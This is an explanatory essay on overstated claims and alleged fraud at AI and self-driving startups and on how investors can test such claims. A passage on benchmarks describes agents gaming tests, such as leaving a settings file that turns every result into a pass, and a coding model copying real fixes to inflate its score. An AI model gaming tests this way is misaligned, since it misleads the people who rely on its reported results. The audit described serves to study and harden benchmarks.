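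TuSimple's shareholders sued, alleging that the company had overstated its safety record before going public and had hidden that three insiders controlled Hydron. They claimed that TuSimple planned to fix its technology's problems on American roads and then transfer the improved version to Hydron. In August 2024 the two sides filed a preliminary settlement of $189 million, subject to a judge's approval. All the defendants, including executives and the banks that had sold the shares, denied wrongdoing (Stempel, 2024, *Self-driving truck company TuSimple settles fraud lawsuit for $189 million*).

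The settlement does not establish that the shareholders were right. TuSimple's own disclosures support the Hydron allegations about paid hours and shared information, but don't show that insiders meant to transfer the technology all along. The safety allegation is harder to judge because one crash with people on board shows that the system had a dangerous flaw in April 2022, but not what executives knew when they sold the shares a year earlier.

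Investors would recover only a small part of their money. The shareholders' lawyers could ask for up to 25% of the settlement, about $47 million, which would leave $142 million, or roughly a tenth of what TuSimple raised in 2021. The company paid $174 million of the settlement and its insurers paid the rest, so people who still owned its shares, which by then traded at 20 cents, were partly funding their own compensation.

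TuSimple left the Nasdaq exchange in January 2024 and shut down most of its US operations. In May it settled with the foreign-investment committee without admitting fault. FreightWaves' *TuSimple plans to settle federal fraud lawsuit for $189M* reports that the company then moved into entertainment, planning an animated film and a video game based on the science-fiction series "The Three-Body Problem". It renamed itself CreateAI at the end of 2024.

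### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's case is about what it told car buyers. Its Autopilot feature keeps pace with traffic and helps steer within a lane. The more expensive package, Full Self-Driving, also responds to traffic lights and stop signs. Both are Level 2 systems, so the driver must keep watching the road.

From May 2021, Tesla's website described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) says the cars could not do this when the advertisements ran and still could not in February 2026. The department filed accusations against Tesla in November 2023. After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licenses for 30 days.

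On December 16, 2025, the department adopted the judge's finding that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law, but reduced the penalty. It put the suspension of the manufacturing license on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It had already renamed the other package "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 17, 2026, the department announced that Tesla had complied and would keep both licenses. California is Tesla's largest US market, according to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, so even a month without sales there would have hurt the company.

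Tesla argued that the department had known about both names for years without objecting, and that free speech protected them. After the decision, it posted that "not one single customer came forward" to say there was a problem. It could also point to its website, which told buyers that the features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

The warning is Tesla's best argument, because a buyer who read the whole page would have known to watch the road. But on the same page Tesla promised trips that needed no action from the driver, and a company can't fix a misleading claim just by contradicting it elsewhere. The lack of complaints proves little, since drivers who misunderstood the name may never have had a reason to contact the state. The department can fairly be criticized for its delay, but the delay doesn't make the name more accurate.

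### Elon Musk's missed dates

California's case did not cover Musk's forecasts, though they probably mattered more to investors than the product names.

| When Musk spoke | What he predicted | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla's cars still needed constant supervision |
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip |
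| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxi service |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half of the US population by the end of 2025, if regulators agreed | Rides in two areas, with a Tesla employee in each car |

When car buyers sued Tesla, the company argued that failing to reach a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud. That is right as a general point, and Musk may have believed every one of these dates. The technology also arrived eventually, in the robotaxis that Tesla now runs without a monitor.

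But investors can learn something about a forecaster whose predictions always miss in the same direction. If the four forecasts were independent and each had an even chance of coming true, all four would fail only one time in 16. They weren't independent, because the same mistake about how hard driving is could have made the first three fail. That makes an honest error more plausible for the early dates. By 2019, though, Musk had seen those dates pass, and investors had good reason to discount the next one heavily.

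### Argo AI, Starsky Robotics and Ghost Autonomy

Three other self-driving companies also lost nearly everything their investors had put in, but no regulator or prosecutor charged them with fraud.

| Company | Money raised | What it had built | Why it closed, in its own or its backers' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo AI, closed October 2022 | About $3.6 billion from Ford and Volkswagen | Test cars that ran without a safety driver in Miami and Austin | Profitable self-driving at scale was too far away |
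| Starsky Robotics, closed early 2020 | About $20 million | A truck that drove 9.4 miles on a Florida highway with nobody aboard | AI improved too slowly, and investors lost interest |
| Ghost Autonomy, closed April 2024 | About $220 million | Prototype software for highway driving | No clear path to profit, and scarce funding |

Argo was the closest equivalent to Cruise. In 2021 a deal with the ride-hailing company Lyft reportedly valued it at more than $12 billion. Fifteen months later Ford decided to spend its money on driver assistance instead, Argo failed to attract new investors, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Two years later, GM gave much the same reason for abandoning Cruise's robotaxis. Argo closed without having hidden a crash, which suggests that Cruise might have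 closed even if it had told regulators everything on the first day.

Starsky advertised its use of remote drivers. Its software drove on the highway, and a person in an office steered the truck over the first and last miles. When the company closed, its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote a blunt explanation. He argued that machine learning was sophisticated pattern matching and that each improvement cost more than the last. He also complained that investors preferred new features to the safety work that had made the highway run possible. Founders of failed companies have a reason to blame the market, but Seltz-Axmacher also admitted that his own industry had promised too much.

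Ghost, like Tesla, missed a deadline. In 2019 it planned to sell a kit by 2020 that would let ordinary cars drive themselves on highways, but it never sold one. It then tried to sell its software to carmakers, and in late 2023 it took $5 million from OpenAI's startup fund to try using language models for driving. Ghost closed about five months later. Its investors lost money, but they could see that the kit was late and that the plan kept changing.

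The size of a loss is little evidence of whether anyone lied, since Argo's shareholders lost as much of their investment as TuSimple's did. The accusations against Cruise, TuSimple and Tesla rest on particular statements or omissions that can be checked against records from the time. Cruise's crash report left out what its own video showed, TuSimple's board didn't know about work its own staff had done for Hydron, and Tesla's advertising contradicted its own warnings. Nothing comparable has come to light at Argo, Starsky or Ghost.

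That doesn't prove all three were candid. They were private companies, so few outsiders saw what they told investors, and a startup that has run out of money is rarely worth suing. Argo's founders did keep the confidence of some investors. Within a year of the company's closure, they had started Stack AV, a self-driving truck company, with more than $1 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank.

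## Who uncovers false claims, and why investors miss them

False claims usually come out only if somebody looks for them. Reporters, employees and short sellers found many of the known ones, usually long after investors had paid.

| Company | Who raised the alarm | What they relied on | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate | Reporters, June 2022 | People who knew how orders were placed | 26 months after the first two funds paid |
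| iLearningEngines | Hindenburg Research, August 2024 | Filings, company registers, old web pages | Four months after it joined the Nasdaq |
| Kubient | A co-developer of its software, December 2020 | The test's data folders | Four months after its IPO |
| Builder.ai | Its board, from December 2024, then outside auditors | Sales records | Months after a $50 million loan, years after many investors bought shares |
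| Joonko | An investor, 2023 | A request for bank records | Up to five years after the alleged lies began |

The delay for Joonko comes from the SEC, which dates the founder's alleged misconduct from at least 2018 to June 2023.

Insiders supplied the evidence in several of these cases. The Information drew on two people who knew Nate's practices and two who could see its internal transaction data. The second pair said orders jumped in late 2021 because Nate gave new customers $50 to spend. People opened multiple accounts to collect the money, and orders fell back when the offer ended around Christmas. An investor who saw only that quarter's order count would have thought Nate was growing fast.

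Insiders can't always stop a sale of shares, though. Kubient began one on the very day its co-developer warned the board.

The table makes investors' checks look worse than they are because a fund that spots a problem before investing usually declines, and nobody outside hears about it. One prospective investor in iLearningEngines, for example, found no trace of a supposed $50-million-a-year customer. The table also omits false claims that nobody has found, so typical delays may be longer than it shows.

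### How much fraud stays hidden

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the finance professors Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

Money seems to influence whether employees report fraud. In health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Startup employees often have a reason to keep quiet, because part of their pay is stock that may become worthless if the truth comes out.

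To estimate how many frauds stay hidden, which a count of exposed frauds can't show, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the 2002 collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the old accounts closely.

Suppose the same share of companies, F, was committing fraud among Andersen's former clients and among all other companies. If outsiders catch a fraction d of frauds in normal times and a fraction a under the extra scrutiny, they will catch fraud at a share dF of the other companies and aF of Andersen's former clients. The ratio of these shares is d/a, because F cancels out. Since a can't exceed 1, d can't be larger than that ratio.

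Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) that at least two thirds of frauds go undetected in normal times. They also estimate that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in a given year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

The estimate is valid only if Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. The researchers argue that this was the case, but if Andersen's clients were more dishonest, some of the gap reflects extra fraud and the hidden share is smaller than estimated. The data are also about 20 years old and cover only large listed companies. Startups have fewer outsiders watching them, which would suggest that more of their frauds stay hidden, but nobody has a comparable natural experiment for private companies.

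### How Hindenburg investigated iLearningEngines

Hindenburg's 2024 report on iLearningEngines shows how much an outsider can learn without inside access. iLearningEngines said in its filings that nearly all its business ran through an unnamed "Technology Partner". In November 2023 the SEC asked whether this partner was a related party, meaning a company connected to iLearningEngines' managers or owners. The company said it was not, and five months later it went public through a merger.

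Hindenburg Research first had to identify the partner. The filings mentioned a "Master Agreement" with the partner dated July 1, 2019. After the merger, iLearningEngines published documents for a new bank loan, and one of them named Experion Technologies, a Dubai company, as party to a Master Agreement with the same date.

Hindenburg then found an archived copy of Experion's website from 2020 that listed Harish Chidambaran, the chief executive of iLearningEngines, as Experion's American contact. Indian company records named two senior iLearningEngines employees as directors and shareholders of an Experion affiliate. Records from the United Arab Emirates suggested that the brother of another iLearningEngines manager owned 45% of Experion.

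The accounts also looked odd. In 2023 the partner collected $389.4 million on iLearningEngines' behalf and charged it $388.2 million for services. The companies offset the two amounts, so more than $389 million of revenue reduced iLearningEngines' debt to the partner by only $1.2 million.

Hindenburg's evidence that Experion was a related party is strong because it comes from separate public records. Its evidence on Indian sales is weaker. iLearningEngines claimed $138 million of revenue from India for 2022, while its only Indian subsidiary reported about $850,000 for the year to March 2023. But iLearningEngines could have sold to Indian customers through another entity, such as Experion, and those sales wouldn't appear in the subsidiary's accounts.

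The shares fell as much as 60%, to $1.28, on the day of the report, according to Sapienza (2024), in *ILearningEngines Shares Tumble as Hindenburg Says It’s Short*. The company said the report contained misleading statements. Its board later put senior managers on leave during an internal investigation, according to Hoodline's *Brooklyn Feds Say iLearning's AI Hype Ran on Phantom Customers, Fake Cash* (2026). The criminal charges came almost 20 months after the report. Like Hindenburg, prosecutors allege that most of the revenue was fake, but they describe sham customers and cash that really moved, not just amounts offset against each other.

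The auditor, Marcum, hadn't stopped any of this. Hindenburg pointed out that regulators had fined the firm a total of $13 million in 2023 over the quality of its audits. Those fines were for its work in general and don't prove that it was careless in this case, and the executives allegedly lied to it.

### What a short seller gains, and Andrew Left's conviction

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and later buys the same number back to return to the lender. According to Schwartz (2024), in *Short seller Hindenburg takes aim at AI hype, sinks two companies’ stocks*, iLearningEngines traded at about $3 before Hindenburg's report and fell below $1.50 afterward. Someone who had borrowed a million shares, sold them at $3 and bought them back at $1.50 would have made $1.5 million, less the cost of borrowing.

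The prospect of a profit like that makes it worthwhile to spend weeks searching company registers. It also gives the short seller a reason to exaggerate, because they profit if the price falls, even if the report is wrong. Hindenburg disclosed its position in iLearningEngines at the top of its report, so readers at least knew about the conflict of interest.

A fall in the share price is poor evidence that a short seller's report is true. Two days before the iLearningEngines report, Hindenburg accused Super Micro, a maker of AI servers, of accounting manipulation. Super Micro's shares fell as much as 26% the next day, but the company also announced that day that it would file its annual report late. Super Micro said Hindenburg's report contained "false or inaccurate statements".

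The best-known short seller to abuse this position is Andrew Left, who published as Citron Research. On June 1, 2026, a Los Angeles jury convicted him on 13 of 17 counts, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026). One count was for running a securities fraud scheme and the other 12 were for securities fraud.

Prosecutors said that Left's trades contradicted what he told the public about them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* gives one of their examples. In November 2018 Left bet that Nvidia's share price would rise, then tweeted "Citron buys $NVDA" and predicted that the shares, then trading at about $144, would reach $165 before they fell to $120. Less than two hours later, with the shares at $150 to $151, he sold everything he had bought before the tweet and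 made at least $960,000.

Left testified that he had never said anything about a company that he didn't believe, and that no law set how long he had to hold a position after commenting. After the verdict, he said the jury had got it wrong. In late August he was awaiting sentencing on August 31 and had indicated that he would appeal.

We can infer little from the verdict against Andrew Left about whether short sellers' reports are accurate. The law firm Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* points out that the government's case did not depend on Left's reports being untrue, and that regulators later pursued some of the companies he had criticized.

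Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale, told Bloomberg that the verdict against Andrew Left would scare short sellers "into silence". Left had disclosed that he might close his positions once he published, and prosecutors argued that he should have said he intended to. Short sellers first responded to the verdict by rewording their own disclosures. Muddy Waters, another short-selling firm, used to disclose that it would begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and has added "possibly all", according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

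If clearer disclosure is enough, the verdict should do little to discourage honest research. But some institutions that invest in short-selling funds are waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to keep investing. Carson Block, who runs Muddy Waters, also argues that the judge was wrong to apply a rule to Left that was meant for companies that sell shares.

### What private companies escape

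Investors normally can't sell a startup's shares short, so someone who had worked out in 2020 that clerks were placing Nate's orders could have warned people but couldn't have made money from the discovery.

Private companies also publish far less. Hindenburg found Experion's name in a loan document that iLearningEngines had to make public because the company was listed. A private borrower could have kept the same document private.

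The timing of two of Hindenburg's reports fits this explanation. iLearningEngines had existed since 2010, but Hindenburg published its report four months after the company listed. Nikola had unveiled its truck in 2016, and Hindenburg published its report three months after the company's shares began trading. Early investors can't rely on that scrutiny, because it tends to come when they are already trying to sell.

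Existing investors have a weak incentive to speak up about false claims, because a fund that exposes a lie at a company it has invested in can wipe out the value of its own holding.

### Why professional investors miss it

In a competitive funding round, a fund may have only days to decide. It can read the pitch deck, watch a demonstration and phone the customers the founder suggests, but it rarely has time to examine a sample of orders or get records directly from the bank.

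But lack of time doesn't explain the Nate case. A fund's employee asked Albert Saniger how often a human had to get involved, and by the SEC's dates, the fund paid almost five weeks after he answered. That was more than enough time to look at a dashboard. The employee asked the right question, but asked only Saniger, who had the most to gain from a false answer.

The SEC similarly asked iLearningEngines whether its partner was a related party. GameOn's director did better by going to the bank, but the founder's wife had allegedly gone there first.

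**Later investors often rely on an earlier investor's reputation** instead of checking a startup's claims themselves. Nate's backers included well-known venture firms such as Coatue Management and Forerunner Ventures, so later investors could reasonably assume that somebody had examined the company. Suppose 10 of every 100 startups seeking money make a serious false claim, and a thorough test catches 8 of the 10. Of the 92 startups that pass, 2 have made false claims, or about 2%. If the first investor runs that test only one time in four, it will catch 2 of the 10 on average, leaving 8 among the 98 that pass, or about 8%. A second fund that assumes the test was always run will underestimate the risk by a factor of about four.

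Follow-on investments can mislead in the same way. The fund whose employee had tried the app put another $5.4 million into Nate's next round, according to the SEC. A new investor could easily have taken that as an endorsement from someone with inside knowledge of the product.

**Partners without technical training** may check the wrong thing. Nate had bought real AI technology and employed data scientists, so an investor who asked whether it had an AI team would have got a truthful yes. To find the problem, an investor had to ask what share of orders the team's software completed, and then ask to see the data.

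**Founders control what investors see.** If five funds each have an independent 80% chance of exposing a fake product, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.03%. Nate's alleged "VIP" list would have removed that independence, because workers would have promptly completed every fund's purchase by hand, and five tests would have revealed no more than one. The US Department of Justice also alleges that Saniger repeatedly assured investors during due diligence that the app was fully automated except for "edge cases". An investor who came across a clerk's work could then have taken it for one of those exceptions.

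Founders may also have good reasons to refuse access, such as customers' privacy or the fund's stake in a competitor. An investor can therefore infer little from a refusal unless the founder also turns down a narrower request that would protect the same information.

### "We can afford a few frauds"

Venture investors can reply that missing some frauds is part of the business. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 30 startups, and one of them eventually returns $500 million. If three of the others are frauds, the fund loses $30 million on them, much less than it would give up by not investing in the winner.

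Suppose thorough checks would have caught all three frauds, but some founders won't wait for them. Ignoring the cost of the checks, the fund breaks even if they reduce its chance of investing in the winner by 6%, since 6% of $500 million is $30 million. A month-long audit could easily reduce that chance by more than 6% in a round that other funds want to join.

The argument justifies skipping the audit, but not skipping an hour with the dashboard, which few founders with a working product would refuse a fund. It also works only for small stakes spread over many companies. A fund with a third of its money in one late-stage company can't treat a fraud there as a routine loss.

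Lenders, employees and later investors lose money along with the fund, and honest competitors lose funding they might have won. Matthew Podolsky, the acting US attorney who announced the charges against Saniger, said this kind of deception "diverts capital from legitimate startups". A fund that ignores those losses when deciding how much to check will check less than would be best for everyone.

### Software that looks for AI washing

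Checking would take less work if software could pick out suspicious companies. Wen and Guo (2026), in *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning*, tried this on disclosures made between 2019 and mid-2025 by 4,892 companies listed in mainland China. They treated each company's disclosures in each quarter as one case, for a total of 88,412.

Their system extracts specific claims about AI from a company's reports, an average of 14 per case. For each claim, it finds the five most relevant images or video clips from the company's own material and checks whether they support or contradict it. It then compares the claims with evidence that is harder to fake, including AI patents, job advertisements, research spending and purchases of computing equipment, and produces a risk score from 0 to 100.

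Among cases from 2024 and 2025, 89% of those the system flagged had been labeled as AI washing, and it caught 87% of all the cases with that label. For the best earlier system that Wen and Guo tested, the figures were 75% and 73%.

The main doubt is about the labels. Wen and Guo first picked out 21,847 candidates whose companies were in the top quarter of their industry for talk about AI and the bottom quarter for investment in it. The finished system also uses patents and research spending, so it may partly reproduce the rule behind the labels. Experts, including former regulators, reviewed only 8,000 cases, but the data include 10,972 labeled as washing. At least 2,972 of those labels therefore had no expert review.

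Wen and Guo also checked their labels against 1,247 cases in which the Chinese securities regulator had confirmed a violation, and report that 88% of the labels were correct. The 88% figure can't be true of the whole dataset, because 1,247 is only 11% of 10,972. They may have used a smaller sample for this check, but they don't describe one.

One of their examples shows how hard the judgment is. A manufacturer claimed that its AI detected defects on all 12 production lines with 99.7% accuracy. The system treated the company's video as contradicting this claim because it showed an inspector reviewing parts that the AI had flagged. But a person can review flagged parts even if the AI works as claimed. The better evidence was that the company had no recent AI patents or job advertisements for AI staff.

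Young AI companies with ambitious plans and little to show yet accounted for 41% of false alarms, the largest share. Wen and Guo sensibly recommend using the score only to decide which companies a human should examine first. In their trial with 14 regulatory analysts, those who received the system's evidence reports finished 43% faster and caught more true cases, though the trial was small.

The system would be less useful for startups, which publish few of the documents it needs. It also looks for a gap between a company's claims about AI and its investment in AI, and some of the worst alleged frauds had no such gap. Builder.ai's code generator worked, for example, and the alleged fraud concerned its sales figures.

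## How to test a company's claims before believing them

When the fund employee asked how often people stepped in at Nate, the only evidence for the answer was Albert Saniger's word. Evidence is stronger when it is harder to fake. A founder can make up a slide alone in an afternoon, but faking two years of customer payments takes money and accomplices.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of listed US companies. Its standard *AS 1105* treats evidence that an auditor obtains directly as more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and an original document as more reliable than a photocopy or scan.

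### Evidence ranked by how hard it is to fake

| Evidence, weakest first | What faking it takes | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Slides and videos | An afternoon, or enough takes | The system may have worked once |
| Named partners | A logo copied from a website | The two companies have been in contact |
| Benchmark scores | A hand-picked version, leaked answers or a flaw in the scoring | Rough ability at one kind of task |
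| A trial on inputs the tester chooses | Hidden workers, or a different system behind the screen | How often the product succeeds |
| Logs and invoices | False records that match at the company and its suppliers | Who or what does the work |
| Bank confirmation obtained directly | Help inside the bank, or real cash sent in a circle | The money exists |
| Customers who renew and pay | Accomplices with money, for a year or more | The product is worth its price to somebody |
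| The company bears the cost of failure | Losses that grow with every sale | The company believes its own claim |

Not every row applies to every claim. A bank, for example, can confirm how much cash a company has without knowing whether its software works. An investor should decide which claim the price depends on, then look for the lowest row that can support it.

A company's logo is weak evidence that it is a customer, because a startup may display the logo after almost any contact between the two. 11x, a startup that sells AI agents for finding sales prospects, displayed the logos of the software companies ZoomInfo and Airtable. TechCrunch's *a16z- and Benchmark-backed 11x has been claiming customers it doesn’t have* reports that both companies said they had only run short trials and were not customers. Other logos were genuine. 11x said it promptly removed inaccurate mentions when asked,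 and blamed human error for a few exceptions.

Even a real business relationship may bring in no income. In *United States of America v. Alexander Charles Beckman and Valerie Lau Beckman* (2025), U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors allege that GameOn gave its chatbot to some customers as a free pilot with no contract, and promised to pay large annual fees to a few prominent ones. So it's worth asking a partner who pays whom, and how much.

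Benchmark scores can be easy to fake. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited ten popular tests of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as fixing code or using websites. Their tool searched each test for flaws to exploit, and it got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. On SWE-bench Verified it needed only nine lines of code, because an agent can leave a settings file that changes every test result to a pass.

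The team attacked these tests on purpose, so the audit doesn't show that published scores are false. But models also take such shortcuts unprompted. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose claimed SWE-bench score was 81.4%. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fix from the project's history. If it would otherwise have failed those tasks, its score should have been about 61%. A developer can report a score like that in good faith if nobody reads the records of the runs.

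Better design helps. On four of the benchmarks, the team cut the share of tasks open to cheating from nearly 100% to under 10%.

### A fair trial

Suppose a startup claims that its software finishes 95 of every 100 invoices without human help. A prospective investor, or a customer who agrees to help, picks 200 invoices at random from its own files. Before the startup sees any of them, the tester writes down the correct answers and what will count as a failure. The startup can have a separate practice batch, because a good product may still need adjusting to a new client's paperwork. After practicing, the startup may not change the software.

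The tester then runs all 200 from an account that the startup can't link to an investor, with none of the startup's staff in the room or on a call. The tester counts every run, including crashes.

A quick trial on a handful of invoices can mislead both sides. If the startup's claim of 95% is true, about 10 of the 200 invoices will fail. Suppose the tester decides beforehand to accept up to 19 failures. A startup with a true rate of 95% would then fail the test only about 0.3% of the time, and one with a true rate of 85% would pass about 1.5% of the time. With 20 invoices and one failure allowed, the 95% startup would fail about 26% of the time, and the 85% startup would pass about 18% of the time.

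Setting the test's rules beforehand also stops anyone from explaining failures away. A startup that fails on 30 of 200 invoices has a success rate of 85%. If it persuades the tester afterward to exclude 20 of those failures as "bad scans", the rate becomes 170 out of 180, or 94%. Saniger's email to the fund included similar exclusions, such as declined cards and sold-out goods.

Partway through the run, the tester should sharply raise the number of invoices without notice, preferably at night, because clerks can't speed up the way software can. Afterward, the startup should hand over the log of every human action on those invoices, which the tester can compare with the completion times to measure the automation rate.

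The trial also has to test the product customers will get. In September 2024 Matt Shumer of the startup HyperWrite released a language model, Reflection 70B, with impressive scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the public version and found it worse than Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Shumer said something had gone wrong when the model was uploaded, according to VentureBeat's *New open source AI leader Reflection 70B's performance questioned, accused of fraud*.

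Artificial Analysis then got private access to a version on a remote server. That version did better, though not as well as first claimed. But the firm said it couldn't verify what it had been testing, according to a statement reposted in Enigrand's *Third party evaluation on this so-called "LLM"* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Shumer's explanation may have been true, but a test on a private server can't show whether it was, because the server could be running any model.

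Where possible, testers should run the software offline on their own computers, so that no person or other company's model can help. Products that depend on large cloud models can't run this way, but testers can at least buy the version sold to the public, using an ordinary account.

### Confirming money and customers directly

Investors can copy most of the routine auditors use to check a company's figures with its bank and customers. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, the auditor chooses which items to check, writes directly to the bank or customer, and gets the reply directly from them. If the reply goes to the company instead, the auditor asks the bank or customer to send it again. A spoken answer alone doesn't count. A reply from an unexpected address, or one without a signature, may mean someone intercepted the request.

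A form asking a customer to confirm its payments to a company works better if it leaves the amount blank. A busy or friendly customer may agree if an investor asks, "Did you pay $400,000 last year?", but has to look the figure up if asked how much it paid. The PCAOB acknowledges that blank forms may get fewer replies.

The investor also has to find the customer contact without the founder's help. The SEC (2020) alleged that the startup Benja falsely claimed Nike and Patagonia as customers and kept up the deception partly by impersonating customers on calls with at least one investor. Prosecutors allege that GameOn's founder, Alexander Beckman, used the names of at least seven real people without permission, along with fake emails and signatures. Beckman and his wife, Valerie Lau Beckman, pleaded not guilty in January 2025, according to ThePrint. An investor who called the customer's main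 switchboard and asked for the accounts department would be much harder to fool.

Direct confirmation fails if the customer is part of the scheme. iLearningEngines' alleged sham customers could have answered an auditor's letter, and the money allegedly did pass through real accounts. Auditors must consider whether whoever replies has a reason to mislead them. An investor can also compare the company's customers with everyone it pays. Any name on both lists needs an explanation because it may indicate round-tripping.

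Renewals are stronger evidence than first sales. 11x asked many prospects to sign a one-year contract that they could leave after about three months, and counted the whole year in its annual recurring revenue (ARR). One employee told TechCrunch that the company might report $14 million in ARR when contracts past the three-month point came to about $3 million, and estimated that it was losing 70–80% of its customers.

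11x disputes this account. It said its investors had reviewed customer contracts and knew that it reported "contracted" ARR. It also said its retention rate had reached 79%. Benchmark, one of its investors, said 11x had told it about the break clauses. Both accounts could be accurate if early customers left and later ones stayed.

An investor can check whether a company keeps its customers by taking every customer that signed in one month a year ago and counting how many still pay. One venture investor who was considering 11x's Series A round asked its customers about the product. They had been satisfied at first, but after a month the AI wasn't finding them useful leads, so a call in the first week would have produced a good reference.

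### Making the company pay for failure

A company that expects its product to work can afford to promise compensation when it doesn't. Suppose the invoice startup charges 50 cents per invoice and pays the customer $20 for each one it gets wrong. If it gets 1% of invoices wrong, the payments average 20 cents per invoice and the startup keeps 30 cents before other costs. If it gets 5% wrong, the payments average $1 and the startup loses an average of 50 cents per invoice. A founder who knew the true error rate was 5% probably wouldn't agree to those terms.

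This guarantee doesn't show that software did the work, because careful clerks could meet it too. A promise to charge a fixed price well below the cost of a clerk, at any volume, for several years, would be better evidence. Removing the safety driver from a robotaxi and paying for its crashes is a similar commitment.

An investor should check how much cash a startup has before giving its guarantee much weight. A startup that has just raised a large round can cover losses on a guarantee with investors' money for a long time, and one that is nearly bankrupt has little left to lose. The investor can also pay in stages, with the second payment due when the investor's own trial shows the agreed automation rate.

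### What a company adds to a model anyone can buy

Startups can now rent or download capable models, so a product may do well in a trial because of somebody else's model. An investor therefore needs to know what the startup itself has added.

A startup's advantage may be data that competitors can't get, such as years of corrected invoices that it has a legal right to use. It may be distribution, meaning existing customers who would find it a nuisance to switch. It may be engineering, such as extra training, error checks and connections to the customer's other software. The startup may also have no advantage. Elsayed describes companies that justify the AI label by adding a basic ready-made model that doesn't change the product's results.

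An investor can test how much an invoice-processing startup's engineering and data add by giving the same 200 invoices to its product and to the underlying model with a few sentences of instructions. If the product finishes 190 and the bare model finishes 120, the startup has added a lot. If the bare model finishes 187, customers could soon do without the startup, unless it has an advantage in price or distribution.

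In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a popular tool for programmers and was valued at $29.3 billion, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer known as Fynn recorded what the tool sent over the internet and found Kimi's name in the model's label, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Fynn wrote that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" (reinforcement learning, a kind of further training).

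Cursor confirmed the connection within hours, and a co-founder said it should have disclosed the base model. The company said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power used to build Composer 2, and its own training for the rest. Moonshot said Cursor's use of Kimi was licensed.

Computing power measures effort, but investors are paying for results. Cursor's own benchmark gave Composer 2 a score of 61.3, against 44.2 for its predecessor, but seeing what Cursor added requires a comparison with plain Kimi K2.5. There is better evidence from Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, which also started from Kimi and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor's engineering seems to be worth something, so the "just Kimi" criticism was probably unfair. The announcement was still misleading because it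 left out Kimi.

### Updating an estimate, with illustrative numbers

Most investors get only some of this evidence, so they have to judge how much each missing piece should worry them. This example uses invented numbers to show the method.

Suppose 10% of startups seeking money are misrepresenting something serious. Of those, 60% refuse a fair trial. Honest startups sometimes refuse too, perhaps because they are short of staff or afraid of leaks, and 15% of them do. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a startup that refuses is misrepresenting something:

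(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.195 ≈ 31%

Now suppose the investor also can't confirm the startup's customers, which happens with 50% of deceptive startups and 5% of honest ones. The calculation is easier to follow with 4,000 startups.

| | Misrepresenting | Honest | Share misrepresenting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All startups | 400 | 3,600 | 10% |
| Those that refuse the trial | 240 | 540 | 31% |
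| Those that refuse and have customers nobody can confirm | 120 | 27 | 82% |

A startup's agreement to the trial is also evidence that it is honest. Of the startups that agree, 160 are deceptive and 3,060 are honest, so the chance of misrepresentation falls to 5% before anyone runs the test.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 10%. With 3% instead, the same two warning signs give 55%. Nobody knows the true share for startups, so an investor should try several values.

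The 82% also assumes that honest startups that refuse a trial are no more likely than other honest startups to have customers nobody can confirm. That may be false, because a startup that works for intelligence agencies might refuse the trial and hide its customers for the same reason. If 25% of the honest startups that refuse also have unconfirmable customers, 135 honest startups remain in the last row instead of 27, and the chance of misrepresentation falls to 47%.

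The signs may not be independent among deceivers either. Founders who fake the software often have real customers, as Nate did. If only 30% of the deceivers who refuse have customers who can't be confirmed, the last row has 72 deceivers and 27 honest startups, so 73% of the startups in that row are deceivers.

A common version of this mistake is counting one sign twice. If a fund hears about the refusal from the founder and then from another investor, it has still learned only one fact. Treating the two reports as separate signs would raise the estimate from 31% to 64%.

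### Honest companies that look suspicious

In the example, 540 of the 780 startups that refuse a trial are honest, so an investor who treated every refusal as proof of fraud would be wrong about 69% of them.

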